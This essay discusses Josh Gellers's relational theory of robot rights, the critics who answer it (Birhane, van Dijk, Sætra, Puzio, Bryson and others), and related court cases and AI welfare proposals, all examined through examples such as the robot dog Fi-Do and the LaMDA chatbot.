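The law against burglary already covers most of what happened to Fi-Do. A court could order the burglar to return the charger or pay for a new one, and Fi-Do would presumably work as before. The price of a charger doesn't reflect the companionship the woman lost, but a legislature could set heavier penalties for stealing things that elderly or disabled people depend on. The burglar would then be punished for the harm to her without anyone having to decide whether Fi-Do is a person.

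Theft law can't help Pat, because the owner hit their own property. A rule against violent behaviour in public could still protect the passengers. *The Social Role Defense of Robot Rights* (2017) gives a broader reason for protecting robots, comparing them to flags, parks and historic buildings, whose mistreatment can harm a society beyond any loss to their owners. It suggests that pranksters in Philadelphia did this kind of harm when they destroyed hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that had crossed Canada. Preventing such harm could justify limits even on what owners do to their robots, much as a preservation law can stop someone from demolishing a historic house they own, even if the house has no rights.

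Most of the reasons Gellers lists under utility are of this kind too, since they concern elderly people, victims of domestic violence and live animals. One also concerns robots, because he suggests that making Fi-Do a legal person might lead people to treat robotic animals more humanely. That supports a right for the robot itself only if humane treatment benefits the robot. Gellers doesn't use the case that would really test the idea of robot rights, in which Pat's owner hits it at home, nobody sees, and the owner never becomes more violent towards people. If the blow is still wrong, it is because of Pat. Many people would say that depends on whether Pat can feel it, which brings back the properties approach.

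### The unloved machine

Suppose the factory made a second robot dog identical to Fi-Do, but its buyer left it unnamed in a cupboard. Fi-Do's name, daily company and place in the household count in its favour under contextuality, and the second dog has none of these. A framework that depends on affection gives the least help to the machine most likely to suffer neglect, assuming a machine can suffer at all. Anti-cruelty laws, by contrast, protect even a stray dog that nobody loves, because it can feel pain.

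Gellers can answer that his ethic covers all vulnerable things, whether or not anyone cares about them. The second dog is vulnerable in that it needs charging, as Fi-Do does, but a phone needs charging too. If an owner's affection does raise a robot's standing, manufacturers can raise it by designing lovable robots, which companies that sell companion robots already have commercial reasons to do.

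### Duties and liability

Some legal scholars think robots fail at an earlier stage. S. M. Solaiman argues that a legal person must be able to exercise rights and perform duties, and needs awareness and choice to enjoy its rights. In his view, companies and religious idols can be legal persons because humans act for them and look after their interests. He argues that robots lack both the required abilities and this kind of human support, so he treats them as products and would hold their makers, users or owners liable.

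Gellers objects that Solaiman doesn't distinguish, as Visa Kurki does, the capacity to have rights and duties from the competence to enter into legal relations with others. For example, a baby can inherit a house but can't sell it. Gellers adds that humans who can't bear duties still have moral rights, and that the Glaciers court gave nature legal rights without requiring duties in return. He concludes that neither moral nor legal rights require an ability to perform duties. He hasn't been entirely consistent about this, since he told a reader in an online exchange after the book appeared that rights also require responsibilities.

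Still, the book's reply succeeds against the claim that robots can't have rights *because* they can't have duties, though it doesn't show what robots would need instead. Kurki's own answer, in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023), closely ties claim-rights (rights that place duties on others) to ultimate value. He holds that idols and bodies of water lack such value and so aren't legal persons, whatever a court or parliament declares. He allows that some human groups can hold claim-rights because they are a shared project of human beings. Gellers borrows Kurki's distinction to defend robots, but on Kurki's fuller view a court or parliament couldn't give a robot claim-rights merely by declaring it a person.

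Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant make the liability objection. They accept that the law could make a robot a person, and that legal persons needn't all have the same rights and duties. But they worry that people would use robot persons to avoid paying for harm. They cite the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council couldn't pay its debts, and its creditors found no way to recover the money from the member states. A robot with an empty account could leave its victims in the same position, and a court couldn't usefully imprison it.

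Gellers's reply does not answer this half of the objection. The law could limit the danger by giving robots rights but no duties and keeping their owners liable, as it does when a dog bites someone, but his framework does not require this. Gellers also says that treating companies and ships as persons has been useful partly because it shields humans from liability. An assessor judging a robot's utility could therefore count as an advantage exactly what Bryson, Diamantis and Grant fear. The moral route carries the same risk, since calling a robot a moral agent may take some of the blame off its programmers.

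### A chatbot without a body

Fi-Do and Pat both have bodies, which Gellers's definition of a robot requires. Gellers notes that Alan Winfield's less strict definition would include a phone running an AI assistant. Gellers also uses Samantha, the bodiless companion in the 2013 film *Her*, as an example of a machine that might qualify for a low level of moral status.

LaMDA raised the question of personhood outside fiction. Lemoine says in the introduction to his published transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, that the chatbot repeatedly said it wanted to be heard and to be respected as a person. According to Philosophy Now's *AI and Human Interaction*, he made three separate claims, that LaMDA was sentient, that it was conscious and that it was a person, and he invited a lawyer to his home after LaMDA asked for one. Google dismissed his claims and fired him. Byford and Gellers (2023) discussed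 the controversy and the conditions for legal personhood in *75. The moral status of non-humans with Josh Gellers*, an episode of the *Machine Ethics* podcast.

On the book's criteria, LaMDA does better than Fi-Do in some respects. Its fluent talk about fears and hopes made mentality and autonomy more apparent, at least to Lemoine, and his sense of responsibility towards it would count under contextuality. Its obvious weakness is physicality, since it has no body. Gellers cites an experiment by Kwak and colleagues in which people showed more empathy towards a robot with a body than towards one without. But no criterion has a threshold, so lacking a body can't exclude a chatbot from personhood and only counts against LaMDA by some unstated amount.

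She would also find it harder to identify what she was assessing. Fi-Do is one object in one apartment, whereas a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once. The candidate for personhood might be the underlying model, a single conversation, or, because Gellers allows for "hybrids" of humans and nonhumans, a user and chatbot together. Lemoine's attachment might support a claim for the conversation he took part in but do little to support one for a stranger's conversation about the weather.

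*Subject-of-a-Text*, a blog post responding to Gellers and David Gunkel, asks whether GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator, could have a moral right to be credited as the author of what it produces. Such a right wouldn't require a body. The post accepts rights for animals because they have experiences of their own, but concludes that GPT-3 can't have the experience that authorship requires. Gellers's framework doesn't require experience, so an assessor could still consider the utility of crediting the machine. The most likely benefit is that readers would know a machine had produced the text, and a labelling rule could achieve that without making GPT-3 an author.

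## Critics of relational robot rights and Gellers's replies

Some critics would refuse to assess Fi-Do, Pat or GPT-3 at all. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Abeba Birhane, who works in computer science, and Jelle van Dijk, who works in design, argue that a robot isn't the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to. Their argument starts from what human beings are like.

### Lived experience

Birhane and van Dijk think the idea of robot rights follows naturally from a common picture of the mind, in which thinking is like software and the body is the hardware it runs on. If a person is only a complicated arrangement of physical processes, engineers could in principle build one, and there would be no reason to refuse it rights. They accept this reasoning but reject the picture of the mind behind it. In their view, being human means living in a body among other people and understanding things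 through what one can do with them. A park bench, for example, means something different to a skateboarder than to a homeless person. They see technology as part of this life, like a blind person's cane, which extends the person's body and helps them perceive the street without perceiving anything itself.

They also use Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful shocks to a man who was really an actor. Some volunteers suffered badly, and one checked the death notices in a New Haven newspaper, fearing that the man had died. Birhane and van Dijk compare the robot to the actor. In their view, someone who treats a robot as a slave may harm himself or society but does the robot no injustice, so the blow on the subway could wrong the passengers but not Pat.

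But the comparison is circular, because the two sides disagree about whether a sophisticated robot could be hurt. Milgram's actor was unhurt because no current ran through him, and anyone could have checked the wiring.

Gellers replies in the first chapter of *Rights for Robots*, where he calls the paper "logically flawed and deeply contradictory". He argues that its full title, *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*, is both a straw man and a false dichotomy. He says that supporters of robot rights aren't concerned solely with human welfare, and that a society can pursue both robot rights and human welfare.

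The charge of a false dichotomy is only partly right. A legislature can regulate biased software and protect robots in the same session. But Birhane and van Dijk mainly object that scholars who debate imaginary machines overlook the people whom existing ones harm through bias, exploited labour and lost privacy. Compatible goals can still compete for researchers' time. Sætra (2021), otherwise a critic of Gellers's side, gives a better answer in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*. He rejects the idea that all research should go to whatever problem the critics rank highest.

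The straw man charge is harder to support, because Birhane and van Dijk don't claim that every supporter of robot rights cares only about humans. They describe one group of supporters who would give rights to machines that resemble us, and another who hope the debate will help oppressed people.

Gellers also accuses Birhane and van Dijk of contradicting themselves. They write that technologies are "always already part of ourselves", which he says leaves them no basis for separating humans from machines. But a thing can be part of someone's life without having a life of its own. A thief who takes a blind man's cane wrongs the man, not the cane, however much the cane has become part of him. Birhane and van Dijk say outright that humans and technology are intertwined "but not symmetrical", so there is no contradiction. Gellers would have to rely on New Materialism, which applies to toasters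 as well as robots.

Birhane and van Dijk's distinction is harder to defend for machines with living parts. *Consider the Xenobot*, a paper by Gellers and Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj, discusses xenobots, tiny machines that scientists build from frog cells. A xenobot has a living body that responds to its surroundings. If it still can't have rights, that must be because it has no experience, which makes rights depend on properties again. By that standard, the Whanganui River couldn't have rights either, and Gellers might have done better to press that point. Birhane and van Dijk would then have to say that the river's rights are a legal device for protecting something else, and explain why the law couldn't use the same device for robots.

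### Who gains from robot rights

Birhane, van Dijk and the law professor Frank Pasquale (2024) argue in a second article, *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, that the best analogy for robot rights is corporate rights. They call the idea of robot rights a "smoke screen". Gellers treats corporate personhood as evidence that a legal person needs no mind, but Birhane and colleagues say that it has weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters.

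Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale predict that powerful companies will escape responsibility once they can program machines "to claim rights to be left alone by the state". In practice, a machine's rights could easily end up protecting whoever runs it. The critics add that AI systems are never fully autonomous, because they depend on natural resources and on human labour, much of it exploited.

The critics argue that machines can't have rights, yet they also worry that courts might grant them. These claims are consistent only if the first is about moral rights and the second about legal ones. The critics' comparison with American gun law is less convincing. They say the Supreme Court has put gun owners' rights above public safety, but those rights belong to the owners, not the guns. The example suggests that people can shield a dangerous technology from regulation without giving it rights.

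The same introduction mentions the environment as something that AI damages, which points to a difference that Gellers's analogy leaves out. A river's right restrains the people who pollute it, but a robot's right might restrain anyone who wanted to inspect it or switch it off, including the public bodies that regulate its maker.

Natural and artificial entities can have the same legal form of personhood. *I Am the Text. The Text is Me*, a blog post on the Whanganui River settlement, notes that New Zealand's government compared the river's personhood to a company's. The post praises the settlement but questions whether it is the breakthrough for robots that Gellers and Gunkel imagine. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, argues that Christopher Stone's case for trees differs fundamentally from recent proposals for electronic persons because Stone wanted the law to help change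 public attitudes for the planet's sake.

People with little else in common have turned to legal personhood. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) lists three examples from early 2026: a Māori politician introduced a bill in New Zealand to recognise whales as legal persons, a coalition of tribes granted personhood to the Colorado River, and Puerto Rico's governor granted legal personality to zygotes. The magazine opposes personhood for both companies and chatbots. But if personhood can be used both to protect a river and to restrict abortion, the corporate and river precedents cannot show whether robots should have it, which depends on whose interests it would serve.

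### Whether the relational approach is still human-centred

Birhane and van Dijk expect opponents to call them human-centred, and they accept the label. Sætra argues that the label also fits the relational thinkers, among whom he counts Coeckelbergh, Gunkel and Gellers.

Sætra separates two views that people tend to confuse. On the first, only humans matter morally, or they matter far more than anything else. On the second, many things can matter, but only because humans value them. The relational approach avoids the first view, but Sætra thinks it is a form of the second, which he calls "neo-anthropocentrism". His reason is that a robot gains its standing from how humans perceive and treat it, regardless of what goes on inside it. He says that in animal ethics, by contrast, a relationship has to run both ways to be worth considering. Gunkel had himself criticised a rival proposal because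 it depended on how "we" see things.

Sætra also argues that the relational approach relies on properties after all. He uses the example of Paro, a robotic seal. If someone has duties towards one Paro because of her rapport with it, she has none towards an identical Paro she has never met. If instead every Paro has a claim because people could bond with it, that claim depends on Paro's properties. People can also bond with almost anything. Sætra mentions the volleyball in the film *Cast Away* and a child's security blanket, and asks who would decide which of these attachments count.

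Gellers had already conceded much of this. His framework considers properties as well as relationships, and Sætra cites a passage from the book's last chapter as a partial concession. Sætra thinks Gellers thereby loses one advantage that relational thinkers claim, which is avoiding disputes about traits. That loss seems worth accepting, given Gellers's own point about Siri and the boulder.

Gellers later made a clearer concession about human-centredness. In *Nature and the Law* (2025), a conference paper on the rights of nature, he looks for ways to learn what nature needs without simply appointing a human to speak for it. For example, judges could hold a trial in the forest itself, or people could take account of where birds migrate. He admits that humans would still start or mediate these processes, which makes them "anthropogenic at best", meaning they come from humans even if they don't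 put humans first.

This distinction helps animals more than robots. Gellers cites a 1978 case in which the US Supreme Court halted a dam to save the snail darter, an endangered fish. Humans wrote and enforced the law in that case, but the dam threatened the fish's habitat regardless of how the judges felt about fish. If a robot's standing comes from how people respond to it, they have no comparable fact to get right or wrong. Gellers could point to the robot's own mental traits, but he has already found those too hard to define or detect.

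### Anna Puzio and the meaning of "ecological"

The philosopher Anna Puzio has the opposite complaint, that robot ethics hasn't taken relationships far enough. In *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), she argues that even Coeckelbergh and Gunkel start from human traits, if only traits that robots appear to have. She calls her alternative "eco-relational", with "eco" from the Greek word for house. A house has many occupants, whereas the word "environment" suggests humans in the middle with everything else around them.

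Puzio holds that people's abilities and actions already depend on animals and machines, whether or not a person can befriend a robot. Some actions are therefore "hybrid", belonging to a human and a machine together. A surgeon operating through a robotic arm might be an example. Puzio also draws on sub-Saharan African ideas of a "web of life", in which a river matters morally because other lives depend on it.

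In *Not Ecological Enough*, Gellers (2024) welcomes her account of how morally significant traits appear in experience. But he thinks she should start from a whole ethical system, such as deep ecology, rather than from single concepts such as agency. He says she misrepresents earlier relational work. He also wants an approach that would include machines because of "their location in and importance to the larger environment".

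Puzio replied within months in *From an Eco-Relational Approach to Ecologically Responsible Robot Ethics* (2024). She says she wanted to criticise robot ethics from within, without importing another theory and its assumptions. She also questions one of Gellers's main defences against the charge that his approach is human-centred, which is that the "us" to whom a robot's properties appear can include nonhumans. Puzio finds this interesting but asks how it would work. For example, a cat may sleep on a robot vacuum cleaner because the machine is warm, but nobody knows how to take account of the cat's view of the machine's moral standing.

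Puzio calls Gellers's book "an important step in the right direction" but also "very vague", because she can't see how to apply a framework that considers both properties and relationships. She notes that G. Beaumier raised the same concern in a 2022 review. Her own approach has a similar difficulty, since she grants that anything can count as a relationship on some definitions, so somebody still has to decide which relationships matter morally.

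Gellers and Puzio agree that robot ethics should be ecological, but this view could support very different policies. Gellers treats it as a reason to include machines. Puzio begins her reply with the harm that technologies do to the world around them, and taking this harm seriously might mean building fewer robots. "Importance to the larger environment" doesn't settle the matter, since something can be important to an environment because it harms it, as when a data centre drains a river.

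### Rights in the courts

Gellers remarks in his commentary that the law is deciding the status of robots before anyone has settled the moral questions. Recent lawsuits partly support his claim, though the arguments in them mostly serve companies. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes several. In a wrongful-death suit over a fourteen-year-old user, the chatbot company Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive, and that product-liability law didn't apply because the company offered a service. A federal judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the law should treat its customer-service chatbot as separate from the airline and responsible for its own actions.

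Allison Stanger and Bruce Schneier conclude that AI companies want a machine's output treated as human speech when rights are at stake, but as the machine's own doing when somebody is to blame. They argue that free speech presupposes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. They want Congress to make companies liable for what their automated systems produce, unless a human adopts the output as their own.

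Air Canada's argument is good evidence for the fear that companies will use robot personhood to avoid liability, but Character.AI's is not, because it relied on the rights of human users. The title also claims more than the argument supports. Even if only humans can have free speech, a law could hold a company liable for its robot and still forbid anyone to torture the robot. These cases show why it matters which rights robots would have, a question Gellers mostly leaves aside. A chatbot's right to speak might protect its maker from regulation, while a right not to suffer might restrict the maker.

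Gellers uses the river cases to show that states can grant legal personality to nonhumans. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman accepts that states could do this for AI systems but thinks they shouldn't.

Gellers and Gunkel have also argued that some robots already have legal rights. According to *The Virginia Incident* (2022), a blog post, they based this on a 2017 Virginia law that gives delivery robots "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". In Wesley Hohfeld's terms, the robot's permission to use the pavement may be only a privilege, and one that belongs to the delivery company, meaning that the company does no wrong by sending its robot there. Gunkel himself says the legislators weren't trying to settle whether robots have moral standing.

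### A defence that doesn't need relationships

Some recent defenders of AI systems base their case on the systems' own capacities rather than on relationships or the legal rights of rivers. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Butlin and colleagues argue that some AI systems may realistically become conscious in the near future, or become agents in a strong enough sense to matter morally. They want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of these capacities, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. Because they don't say what humans would owe such systems, their argument supports moral consideration but not yet legal rights. They also allow that moral standing may have other grounds.

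Gellers rejects mental traits as a single test for rights because experts disagree about them. Long and colleagues see the same uncertainty as a reason to take precautions, and suggest adapting the probabilistic methods that researchers use for animals. Their approach would treat Fi-Do and its neglected twin in the cupboard alike, because the two machines are identical inside. But it has no role for the rights of nature, since a river is neither conscious nor an agent.

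Gellers's *Morality in a more-than-human world* (2025), published in *Science*, reviews books from both sides of this divide. Jeff Sebo, who also co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, urges readers in *The Moral Circle* (2025) to give moral consideration to every being that might matter, with AI systems and even microbes as candidates. The anthropologist Webb Keane is closer to Gellers's approach. His *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025) defines ethics less by minds than by people's interactions with those around them.

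### Gellers's later work

Gellers hasn't withdrawn his claim about robots, and he now makes a broader one in public. The book argued only that some robots could qualify for rights. TEDxJacksonville's *Josh Gellers, PhD*, which describes a talk he gave, says that rights are widening to cover nonhumans "both biological and artificial" and that extending them may be essential to humanity's survival. He has also taken on practical AI work, which included promoting AI literacy and helping to carry out the University of North Florida's AI strategy, according to the university's *Josh Gellers named first faculty fellow for artificial intelligence at UNF* (2025).

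Gellers's 2025 academic work concentrates on nature. In *Nature and the Law*, he argues that the law should "dethrone humans" and sometimes put other beings' interests first. AI appears there mainly as a tool, for instance for decoding animal communication. The closest it comes to a machine with rights is other scholars' proposal to grant "environmental copyrights" to computer models of the ocean. Damage to the real ocean beyond set limits could then count as a violation of the model's rights. The purpose of these rights would be to protect the ocean.

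Some of what Gellers says about rivers makes them harder to use as precedents for robots. He warns against applying the Māori view of the Whanganui River to rivers far from Māori lands, because it reflects one people's relationship with one place. A mass-produced robot has no such place. Gellers could answer that the legal form can be applied to robots without the Māori worldview, but that would leave out the kinship that gave New Zealand a reason to recognise the river.

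In the paper, Gellers also uses a database of initiatives up to 2022 to show that measures protecting nature more often give it legal rights than make it a legal person. He counts 260 approved measures of the first kind and 47 of the second. Their approval rates are similar, at 79 and 76 per cent respectively. Supporters of robot rights might likewise ask for specific protections instead of personhood.

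Gellers has become less satisfied with rights themselves. He still thinks the rights of nature are a positive development, but he says fitting nature into existing law through rights and standing makes only "cosmetic adjustments". He suggests that design could sometimes do more, as when engineers build crossings that let wild animals move safely. This idea suits robots even better than forests, because people design robots from the start. Fi-Do's maker, for example, could have built it to run on any household charger.
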